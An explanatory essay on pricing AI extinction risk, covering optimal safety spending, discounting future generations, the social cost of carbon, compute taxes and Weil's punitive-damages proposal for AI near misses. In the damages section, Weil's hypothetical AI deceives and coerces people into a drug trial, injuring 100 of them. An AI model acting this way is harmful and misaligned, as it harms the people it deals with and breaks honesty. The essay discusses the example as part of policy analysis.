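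With these values, and without counting future generations, the best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best spending level drops to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100 per cent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs.

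Those runs mostly combine a small risk with ineffective spending. Suppose a year's GDP would remove a share ξ of the removable risk, the danger is T years away, and removing all of the removable risk would be worth W years of income. Spending is worthwhile only if, roughly,

ξ · T · W > 1

In the baseline, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would be 0.3, and even the first dollar spent would return less than a dollar in benefits. The case for spending therefore depends both on how much is at stake and on whether safety work succeeds.

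Lashkari thinks it is less clear what the money would buy for AI than for COVID-19. Many proposed safety measures would also slow AI development, so a decision about how much to spend on safety cannot be fully separated from one about how fast to proceed. He notes that all US investment in AI was then about 1 per cent of GDP. Jones's baseline would require nearly sixteen times as much for safety alone, and there may not be enough useful work to spend it on. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones said he could not give an exact figure but thought spending should be far higher than it was. His modelling suggests at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

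### Why a larger stake does not raise spending in proportion

Jones then includes as many future people as there are people alive today. He values each at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, since they would have their whole lives ahead. This raises optimal spending on reducing the risk from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. In the simulations, the average optimum rises from 8.1 to 18.4 per cent, and the share of runs in which spending nothing is optimal falls from 33.1 to 15 per cent.

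He describes this as tripling the stake. His result fits a factor of about 3.7, apparently because he shortens the remaining lives of people alive now by ten years but not the lives of people born later. Exactly tripling the stake in his equation gives about 27 per cent, and in either case spending less than doubles.

One reason is that the most effective safety work is done first. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP removes two-thirds of the removable risk, and spending 29.5 per cent removes 87 per cent. An extra dollar at the higher level reduces the risk only 39 per cent as much as at the lower level. The other reason is that people feel each further sacrifice more. With η at 2, a dollar is worth about 43 per cent more to someone living on 70.5 per cent of their income than to someone living on 84.2 per cent. Together, these changes mean that a given cut in risk requires giving up about 3.7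 times as much welfare, which offsets the whole increase in the stake.

The ratios worked out for the unborn can replace Jones's single future generation. With his other values unchanged, his equation then gives these results:

| Weight on the unborn | Total stake ÷ living's stake | Best yearly spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| Discounted at 3% | 1.6 | 21% | 0.62% |
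| Discounted at 1% | 3.2 | 28% | 0.57% |
| Discounted at 0.1% | 26 | 48% | 0.52% |
| Undiscounted, 700,000 years | 17,500 | 91% | 0.50% |

If every future person counts in full, people now alive should spend 91 per cent of their income for ten years on reducing the risk. That would lower it by about a sixth of a percentage point more than if they spent only what served their own interests. Jones's formula is a rough guess even at ordinary levels of spending, and no economy could run on the remaining 9 per cent, but the result shows how much spending very large stakes can justify.

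### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that demands like these make it unwise to base government policy on concern for future generations. They also think it unnecessary, because the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use supports much more prevention than governments now pay for.

Shulman and Thornley's "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" considers a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. It assumes the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department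 of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

These values are deliberately cautious. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is worth $11.8 million, and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

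The weak point is the assumed cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley judged rather than measured. On their cautious values, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. AI safety and governance account for no more than $10 billion of the package, so the overall result is little evidence of whether AI work in particular is worth its cost. That $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

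Shulman and Thornley contrast this approach with a policy that treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. Such a policy could justify paying researchers to abandon technologies that pose even very small risks, or sealing trained people in underground colonies for life. A government might cut Social Security, medical care and parks to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could sustain such a policy, because most citizens care too little about the existence of future generations.

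They also expect the extra sacrifices to add little safety, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones overlap with them. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the chance of escape, and early detection would halve the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe. Whichever measure is adopted first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the second removes only a quarter of a point.

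Refuges are harder to justify this way. A bunker stocked for rebuilding civilisation might prevent extinction, but it would save very few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice has already counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it.

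Surveys offer some support for their view of voters. The median answer that Coleman and colleagues received, 11 per cent of the world's income, is below Jones's selfish optimum and far below 91 per cent. People also ranked extinction below most everyday issues, so they might not accept even 11 per cent if they had to give up something else for it.

The claim that ordinary analysis would deliver nearly all the available safety is more doubtful. In the table based on Jones's equation, counting the unborn without discounting lowers the final risk from 0.67 to 0.50 per cent. Even this small difference matters to someone who counts the unborn in full, because a sixth of a percentage point of 700,000 years of everyone's present welfare is more than 1,100 years.

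The interests of the living and the unborn also conflict least over safety spending, which protects both. They conflict much more over delay, which could deprive living people of cures. In Bostrom's example, people who consider only their own lives would launch superintelligence at a risk of about 19 per cent, while someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait until the risk was about 1 per cent. A launch could therefore pass a cost-benefit analysis limited to the living and still be disastrous for the unborn.

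Some people who accept that argument might publicly campaign for cost-benefit analysis while privately pressing officials to go further. Shulman and Thornley reject this approach because they think campaigners owe some respect to their fellow citizens' preferences. They also think voters who suspect a hidden plan to burden them may withhold support from measures that would benefit everyone.

### Very large populations and continuing risk

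Estimates of how many people could live in the future far exceed the total from 700,000 years at a constant population. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, over a million times the present population. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If most future minds run on computers, his lower bound is 10⁵⁴ years of experience. The Australian Treasury's lecture cites Toby Newberry's ratio of a billion billion future people for each person who has ever lived, which implies about 10²⁹ future people.

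These estimates show what is possible if humanity lasts, and it may not. The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on this in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who stress the value of preventing extinction also believe the risk is high. But if the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives the present danger, so preventing that danger achieves less.

Suppose humanity has the same chance q of dying out in every century, and each century it survives counts equally. The expected number of centuries is then

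(1 − q) / q

At an extinction risk of 10 per cent a century, humanity can expect to survive 9 more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries, would guarantee this century and leave an expected 9 after it, or 10 in all. At 20 per cent a century, doing the same would raise the expected future from 4 centuries to 5. The gain is one century in both cases, although twice as much risk is removed in the second. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore adds ten years to the expected future when the risk is 10 per cent a century, but only five years when it is 20 per cent.

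An extinction risk of 10 per cent a century, or about 0.1 per cent a year, reduces the expected value of later years just as a discount rate does. At that risk, even someone who refuses to discount welfare would put future generations' stake at only about 23 times that of people alive today, rather than 17,500 times. At 20 per cent a century, it would be about 11 times.

The objection is much weaker if the danger is temporary, an idea philosophers call the time of perils. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in this century and 0.1 per cent in each later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 999 more, so removing this century's risk gains 10 per cent of 1,000 centuries, or 100. Thorstad regards the time of perils as the most promising reply to his argument but sees little evidence that the risk will fall so far. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest one way it could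 happen, in which a society may be advanced enough to endanger itself before it is rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety, and faster growth could shorten that stage.

Another answer is that the long-run risk may be much lower than Thorstad's examples assume. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's hazard of 0.1 per cent a year was at least ten times too high. If annual risks of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally likely, humanity can expect about 5,500 more years. The unborn's stake is then about 140 times the living's. That is more than five times the ratio at 0.1 per cent, but less than a hundredth of 17,500.

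## The social cost of carbon as a model for pricing AI risk

A government that accepted one of these values for humanity's future could charge AI developers for putting that future at risk. The closest precedent is the social cost of carbon, the estimated dollar value of all future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. US agencies began using it regularly in 2008 to account for harm to later generations when writing rules for cars, refrigerators and power plants.

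### From a tonne to a price

The latest federal estimates come from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which uses a four-step method. Analysts first project population, income and emissions as far as 2300. A climate model then converts the emissions into warming, and damage models convert the warming into monetary losses from harms such as poorer harvests, heat deaths and flooded property. Finally, analysts discount those losses to their present value.

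Analysts go through these steps twice, adding a small pulse of emissions the second time. They divide the difference in discounted damage by the number of extra tonnes to get the price of a tonne. They repeat this many times with different assumptions and average the results of three damage models.

The last step has a large effect on the answer, as these figures for emissions in 2020 show:

| Discount rate | $1,000 of damage in 100 years | $1,000 of damage in 200 years | EPA's price per tonne |
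|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $85 | $7 | $120 |
| 2% | $138 | $19 | $190 |
| 1.5% | $226 | $51 | $340 |

Cutting the rate by one percentage point nearly triples the price, with the same science and the same damage. (EPA's rates start at these levels and fall over time, so the two middle columns, which hold the rate constant, are only a guide.)

### Seventeen years of a federal number

Federal rules use the social cost of carbon because of a lawsuit. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a fuel-economy rule back to the Department of Transportation because the department had put no value on cutting carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied, but held that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero".

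The Obama administration set up a working group of agencies in 2009 to agree on common values, which it published in 2010. Later presidents changed them repeatedly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) recounts:

| Year | Price per tonne | Whose losses count | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $50 | Everyone's | 2.5% |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | Those within the US | 7% to 3% |
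| 2021 | $89 | Everyone's | 2.5% |
| 2023 | $140 to $380 | Everyone's | 2.5% to 1.5% |

The comparison is rough because the table mixes dollars of different years, and the 2010, 2021 and 2023 prices are for emissions in 2030. Even so, the price fell to between $1 and $8 largely because the first Trump administration left out damage abroad and raised the discount rates. It used much the same models, and new evidence about the climate had little effect.

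In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He argued that the uncertainties were too great, including those about future population, economic growth, the right discount rate and whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the federal figure, replied that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy, as the journalist Lisa Friedman reported.

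EPA has since removed much of the need for the figure. In February 2026 it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. About two dozen states and a coalition of health and environmental groups are challenging the repeal, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes further repeals in September as legal groundwork for abandoning climate regulation altogether, if the courts allow it.

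### What the courts decided

Judges mostly accepted the social cost of carbon when agencies defended it. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit upheld efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators over manufacturers' objections to the figure, and it let the Department of Energy count damage outside the United States. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal of a rule on methane leaks, partly because the government had ignored the best available science by using a value that counted only domestic damage.

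Two groups of states, one led by Louisiana and the other by Missouri, sued over the social cost of carbon values that President Biden restored in 2021. A judge in Louisiana blocked the values in February 2022, but an appeals court suspended his order within weeks and later dismissed the case. Another appeals court rejected Missouri's suit. Both appeals courts held that the states could not sue over the values until a rule that relied on them had harmed the states, and neither court decided whether the values were correct.

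These rulings stopped agencies from treating climate damage as zero without a good reason, but they didn't require any president to keep a particular figure. Clark's memo points out that the Supreme Court has never required one. It tells agencies that lose on this point in an appeals court to ask the Department of Justice whether they can decline to follow the ruling in other cases.

A price on AI risk would be at least as easy to withdraw. Clark's objection to uncertain dollar figures applies more strongly to extinction, which has no record of past damage. The Ninth Circuit could intervene in 2008 because a law already required the Department of Transportation to set fuel standards, and an AI price would need a similar law.

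### Extinction cannot happen in the models

EPA takes its population figures from outside projections, which do not change with warming. If heat kills a million people in 2150, the damage models multiply those deaths by the value of a statistical life but leave the 2151 population as projected. In the earlier welfare formula, this means the survival term S stays at 1 however hot the planet gets.

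EPA also leaves out most damage from extreme weather and from tipping points, beyond which ice sheets or ocean currents might change abruptly. This counts the omitted damage as zero, and EPA says its prices are probably too low as a result. The 2010 working group tried to allow for disaster by publishing a fourth price, taken from the worst 5 per cent of its model runs. Humanity always survives in those models, so the fourth price could account for a poorer world but not for extinction.

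### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes could dominate the calculation. The value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future depends on how poor people might be when they receive it. With the curvature η at 2, someone who consumes a tenth as much as people do today benefits 100 times as much from that dollar. In the table, each tenfold fall in consumption is assumed to be ten times less likely than the one before.

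| Future consumption compared with today's | Value of an extra dollar | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

Each row adds ten times as much as the row above, so the total has no limit. The total would be finite only if probabilities shrank faster than the stakes grew. For example, if each step were a thousand times less likely than the one before, each row would add a tenth as much as the row above, and the total would settle at about 1.1.

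Weitzman showed why they might not. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption divided by present consumption, with f(y) as its probability density. The expected value of the extra dollar is then proportional to

∫ e^(−ηy) · f(y) dy

As y falls towards minus infinity, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. If f(y) follows a bell curve, it shrinks faster than e^(−ηy) grows, so the integral is finite. But the true spread of outcomes is unknown and may be much wider than the limited record suggests. Once the analyst allows for this, f(y) becomes fat-tailed, meaning that it shrinks only like a power of y. That is too slow to offset the exponential growth, so the integral is infinite. Taken literally, this implies that people today should give up almost everything for a little more security later.

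Weitzman instead put a limit on how bad the outcome could be, which makes the answer finite but dependent on where the limit lies. No climate data can determine where to set it. If the table stops at a thousandth of present consumption, the total is 111, and one more row makes it 1,111.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the risk has fat tails and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that society would pay any amount to avoid even a minuscule chance of ruin, and people don't behave that way. Nordhaus also stressed that governments can learn and change course as warming proceeds. This is a good reply for climate change but a weaker one for a sudden AI catastrophe, which might leave no time to respond.

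Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), accepted that extreme outcomes matter most. But he argued that a fat-tailed risk need not justify more spending than a thin-tailed one if there is a ceiling on how valuable an extra dollar can become. He added that society also faces pandemics and nuclear terrorism and cannot spend an unlimited share of its income on each.

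The infinite value comes from imagining survivors who live on almost nothing, for whom an extra dollar would be worth more and more as they approached having nothing at all. Real people would die well before that point, and an extra dollar would then be worth nothing to them. Extinction also limits the loss, because humanity can lose no more than its whole future. The price of a small risk is therefore finite as long as the value of that future is finite.

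### The price of a one-in-a-million risk

For AI, the equivalent of one more tonne is one more training run or one more release. Its price would be

price = (P₁ − P₀) × L

where P₁ is the probability of extinction if the developer goes ahead, P₀ is the probability if it does not, and L is the loss from extinction. With an added risk of one in a million, the losses worked out earlier give these prices:

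| What counts | Price |
|---|---|
| The developer's own equity of $1 trillion | $1 million |
| 330 million living Americans at $10 million each | $3.3 billion |
| All living people, adjusted for income | $13.1 billion |
| All living people and the unborn, discounted at 3% | $21.1 billion |
| The same at 1% | $42 billion |
| The same at 0.1% | $336 billion |
| The same, undiscounted | $229 trillion |

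At EPA's middle value of $190 per tonne, an emitter would owe $13.1 billion for about 69 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The choice of row can decide whether a project goes ahead. A developer that expects a profit of $20 billion would pay a tax of $13.1 billion and proceed, which is the right result on a strict person-affecting view. If the government also counts the unborn, even at a discount rate of 3 per cent, the tax exceeds the profit and the developer stops. A government that counted only its own citizens, as the US did for carbon from 2017 to 2020, would allow many projects that the rest of the world would want stopped.

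A tax on risk also rewards precautions. If $1 billion of extra testing would halve the risk, the developer would save $6.55 billion in tax by doing it.

### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and utilities and oil companies can measure their emissions. AI's closest equivalent is computing power, but the same number of chips can train a weather model or a system that can design viruses. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that thresholds based on a model's size or training compute are brittle, and that firms will restructure to stay just below them.

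EPA can check its damage models against past harvests and heatwaves, but no such evidence exists for P₁ and P₀. Counting only people alive today, the right price is about $13 million if the true added risk is one in a billion, and $1.3 trillion if it is one in ten thousand. Disagreement over probability alone therefore changes the price by a factor of 100,000, while EPA's three carbon prices differ by a factor of less than three.

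Competition between laboratories complicates the calculation further. Two laboratories might each be about to build a system that would create a 1 per cent risk. If the danger comes from such a system existing anywhere, the second one adds no risk. Each laboratory can then say, correctly, that its rival would have created the risk anyway, so P₁ − P₀ is zero for both. Neither pays any tax, although together they have imposed an expected loss of $131 trillion on living people.

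Even when laboratories act one after another, the order affects how much risk each one adds. James Lester, commenting on a tax proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, whereas the first company to reach a new level of AI capability adds a significant risk and each later one adds somewhat less. A tax at a single rate would therefore undercharge the first company and overcharge the others. However, a later company with weaker safeguards might add more risk than the first did.

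Pindyck has suggested a way around some of these problems for carbon. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he asked experts how likely climate change was to cut world output by a fifth or more, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent it. He divided the expected loss by that fall in emissions, which gave an average price of about $200 a tonne or more. The price was $80 to $100 when he dropped outliers and kept only the most confident experts.

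The same method would spread the whole AI risk over all computing. Suppose AI brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction over a decade in which companies spend $10 trillion on computing. Dividing the $131 trillion cost of that risk by the $10 trillion gives an average tax of about $13 for each dollar of computing. Neither laboratory could avoid the tax by blaming the other. But the tax would also end much computing that endangers nobody, and it would give developers no credit for making their systems safer.

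The biggest difference is that a mistake in the carbon price can be corrected. If the price is too low for ten years, the world warms a little more than it should have, and a later government can raise the price. A developer that pays $13.1 billion for a supposed one-in-a-million risk may be running a one-in-ten-thousand risk, and the government might discover the error only when everyone dies. If nothing happens, the developer will say it was overcharged, and nobody will be able to prove otherwise.

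Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when a limit works better than a tax. If each extra unit does about the same harm as the last, as with carbon over a few years, a slightly wrong tax does little damage. If harm rises steeply beyond some point, a tax set slightly too low can allow a disaster, and a fixed limit is safer. If AI becomes much more dangerous above some level of capability, his argument favours forbidding developers to pass that level until they can show it is safe to do so. The social cost could still help the government decide how strict the limit should be.

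### Taxes on computing power

Jones ends his paper on safety spending by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. He proposes no rate. A 10 per cent tax on a $1 billion training run would raise $100 million. That would equal the expected loss to living people only if the run added an extinction risk of about 1 in 130 million.

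Most proposals to tax AI have aims other than reducing extinction risk. The former presidential candidate Andrew Yang wants a tax on computing power, and the economist Simon Johnson has called one sensible, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Both are responding to job losses. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) considers taxing the arithmetic operations each company performs to discourage waste. One proposal that does address extinction risk, *Data Taxation*, would tax training data to slow progress towards general AI, and some of the revenue could fund safety research. The difficulty is finding a formula that deters dangerous general systems without penalising useful narrow ones.

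Some objections to these taxes don't address the case for pricing extinction risk. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that mass unemployment is very unlikely, and that labour's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. That may be right, but a developer can create a risk of extinction without causing any unemployment.

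Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that a compute tax is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance. Economists generally prefer to tax what people consume, because taxing the inputs to production pushes firms towards less efficient methods. They make an exception for inputs that harm other people, such as coal. Albrecht grants that the tax might make sense to someone who wants less AI, and a government worried about extinction wants less of the most dangerous kind.

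The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* raises a problem that does apply here. A tax high enough to slow AI sharply will raise little money because it shrinks what it taxes, and a tax that raises a lot will probably do little to slow AI. A tax meant to prevent extinction has succeeded if developers abandon their riskiest projects and pay nothing, but Jones's safety research would then need another source of funds.

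Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on society and future generations. For risks from very large models, they suggest taxing profits above an ordinary level, which avoids having to define a dangerous model. They acknowledge that this tax does not price any particular harm. Two companies with the same profits would pay the same tax even if one took a hundred times the risk.

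They also discuss lower taxes for systems that do well on public safety tests. This comes closer to a tax on risk, although companies might learn to pass the tests without making their systems much safer. A tax on computing without relief like this could even discourage safety work, because testing a model and retraining it to behave better both use computing power.

A tax might last longer than the social cost of carbon. Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while most other bills need a larger majority in the Senate. A president could not cancel the tax by executive order, although a later Congress could repeal it by a simple majority.

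Developers could still move their training to a country without the tax. If a dangerous training run moved abroad, the country that taxed it would lose the revenue and its people would face the same risk as before. The move would relieve only local burdens, such as the data centre's demand for water and electricity.

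## Damages when no plaintiff would survive

Under a tax, every developer pays in advance, based on an official's estimate of the risk. Under liability, a developer pays only if its system hurts somebody, but as with the wood stove, expecting the bill gives it a reason to take care beforehand. Suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50 million of injuries. If the developer is liable for them, its expected cost is $500,000. A $200,000 test that halves the risk would reduce that cost by $250,000, so the developer will run the test even if no official has heard of it.

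Gabriel Weil, a law professor who once campaigned for carbon taxes, thinks AI calls for lawsuits instead. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that people harmed by AI can often tell which system hurt them, whereas nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide.

### Where ordinary liability stops

Extinction would leave nobody to sue or be sued, but tort law, which lets people sue over injuries outside any contract, stops deterring additional deaths well before that point. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil puts the largest liability insurance policies at about $10 billion, which covers 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay damages for 100,000 deaths. Further deaths would add nothing to what it could pay, so the threat of damages gives it no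 more reason to avoid killing a billion people than 100,000.

People who are never born have no legal claim. US courts generally let a child who is born alive sue over an injury suffered in the womb, but nobody can sue over never having been conceived.

In almost every US state, a victim's estate can claim what the victim could have claimed just before dying, such as hospital bills and lost wages, and close relatives can claim for their own losses. Neither claim covers the value of life to the person who died. Weil points out that a quick and painless extinction would therefore produce zero damages, even if a court survived. He doubts that judges would reach that result, but he wants states to change their statutes.

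### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond what compensates the plaintiff. Their size would depend on the catastrophic risk the developer took, not on how badly it behaved.

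His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss is $2 billion, and each of the 100 would receive another $20 million.

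In a post addressed to safety researchers, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages. Cₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and Cₜ is the total ordinary damages expected from the developer's conduct. Eₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, Eₚ is 1. If they cut that risk by only a tenth, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average of this measure across all harms people can sue for.

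The last fraction directs more of the money to the injuries that matter most for safety. Suppose deception caused half the injuries in the trial, with an Eₚ of 0.9, and a misread dosage table caused the other half, with an Eₚ of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. People the system deceived would receive $36 million each, and people it gave the wrong dose would receive $4 million each. A developer would gain much more from fixing the deception than from correcting the table.

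To estimate N, Weil would have evaluators judge, for each route to catastrophe, how likely the system is to be capable of it and how likely it would be to take that route if it could. A system with a 1 in 100 chance of being able to build a lethal virus, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing one if able, adds a risk of one in a million. The sum over the routes they identify is a minimum, since evaluators may overlook some. The jury would use the figure that a reasonable developer should have reached before training or releasing the system, rather than the risk remaining at the time of the trial, since the company will probably have withdrawn the system by then.

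### One chance in a million

In the interview, Weil imagines a system that could kill a million people, at odds of 1 in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, at odds of 1 in 1,000,000. At $10 million a life, a million deaths cost $10 trillion, and 1/10,000 of that is $1 billion. The deaths of 8 billion people cost $80,000 trillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. N is therefore $81 billion, about eight times the largest insurance policy. Adjusting the value of life for world incomes, as before, reduces the extinction part to $13.1 billion, which is still more than an insurer would cover.

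These sums count only the living. Weil says he wants developers to feel the loss of "all future civilization" as well as 8 billion deaths, and N could include that loss, but he doesn't estimate it for the unborn. His reasoning makes them hard to include. He describes punitive damages as bringing forward the compensation that victims of a catastrophe could never collect, and people who never exist would have had no compensation to bring forward. A legislature that wanted to count them would have to define N as a loss to society rather than as the total damages from future lawsuits.

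Including them also brings back the problem of defendants who cannot pay, because a developer pays only if a near miss (a small harm that could have been a catastrophe) occurs. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell worked out the general rule in 1998. If a polluter escapes liability three times in four, a court should charge it four times the harm when it is caught. The chance of liability for extinction is zero, so no multiple is large enough, which is why Weil charges developers for near misses instead. But the same rule applies to near misses. If the clinical trial had only a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, an award of $2 billion would cost the developer an expected $200 million, a tenth of the harm it risked. Full deterrence would require an award of $20 billion.

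Weil's formula gives $20 billion if Cₜ is the harm a developer should expect at release, here 10 per cent of $10 million. His worked example uses the $10 million of actual harm, which gives $2 billion. The table uses the stricter version and the earlier ratios between the living and the unborn. Its last column shows how likely a near miss must be for a developer worth $1 trillion to be able to pay the full award.

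| Who counts in the loss from extinction | N | Lowest workable chance of a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| The living | $81 billion | 8% |
| The living and the unborn, discounted at 3% | $130 billion | 13% |
| The same at 1% | $258 billion | 26% |
| The same at 0.1% | $2.1 trillion | None |
| The same, undiscounted | $1,400 trillion | None |

At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, even a certain near miss would lead to damages of twice the company's value. Lawsuits can therefore make a developer account for part of the unborn's loss at ordinary discount rates, but not at very low ones. Lawfare has published a proposal for "shared residual liability" among the leading AI firms, which could increase the money available. Without discounting, however, the damages would be more than twice the world's wealth.

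### What US law allows

A plaintiff has to win an ordinary claim before asking for punitive damages. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the only kind of claim that clearly applies to AI developers today is negligence, which requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. Weil thinks that will often be impossible to prove, because nobody yet knows how to build a safe system. Courts also don't ask whether a careful company should have built the system at all. Weil wants strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, as people who use explosives do.

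Ramakrishnan prefers to develop negligence law. Courts reserve strict liability for activities that are unusual and dangerous in themselves, and powerful AI models may soon be too common to qualify. Strict liability also doesn't account for benefits to outsiders. A model that finds software flaws may help many more defenders than attackers, but its developer would pay for every attack and earn nothing from most of the defence. Weil would subsidise the benefits and still charge for the harm.

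Punitive damages face three further obstacles. The oldest is that the defendant must have acted with malice or recklessness. A company that ran tests and sincerely thought the risk acceptable would usually escape punitive damages. Counting the unborn might help a plaintiff show recklessness, because skipping a precaution looks worse when more is at stake. If a $1 billion test would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, its benefit to the living is 40 times its cost, and counting the unborn at 1 per cent raises that to about 128 times. But a court would first have to accept that the developer owed the unborn a duty of care.

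A second obstacle is the size of the award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court threw out a $145 million punitive award against an insurer in a case with $1 million in ordinary damages. It said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to ordinary damages would satisfy constitutional due process. With $10 million in ordinary damages, a nine-to-one limit would allow $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of what Weil's clinical trial requires. With N at $81 billion, the ratio would be 8,100 to 1. Once such a limit applies, counting the unborn doesn't increase the award, because it raises N but not the limit.

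The Court has allowed exceptions. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. The case is the closest precedent for making a company pay for harm that did not happen.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits its use. An Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in ordinary damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case, although it may consider the danger to them when judging how badly the company behaved. The Court added that the potential harm it had counted in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. For a participant in the clinical trial, a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an extinction is worth $10. The 100 participants could together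 claim $1,000, and the rest of the $80 billion is for harm to people outside the case. Living people could in theory join the suit, unlike people who will never exist.

Weil does not expect judges to overcome these obstacles, and notes that they never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's rule either. A state legislature could abolish the recklessness requirement, and he hopes a statute warning developers in advance would ease the constitutional worry about fair notice, but a warning would not answer the objection in *Philip Morris*. A legislature might do better to call the charge a civil penalty and collect it for the public. Weil already suggests paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund.

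### Disasters without a warning

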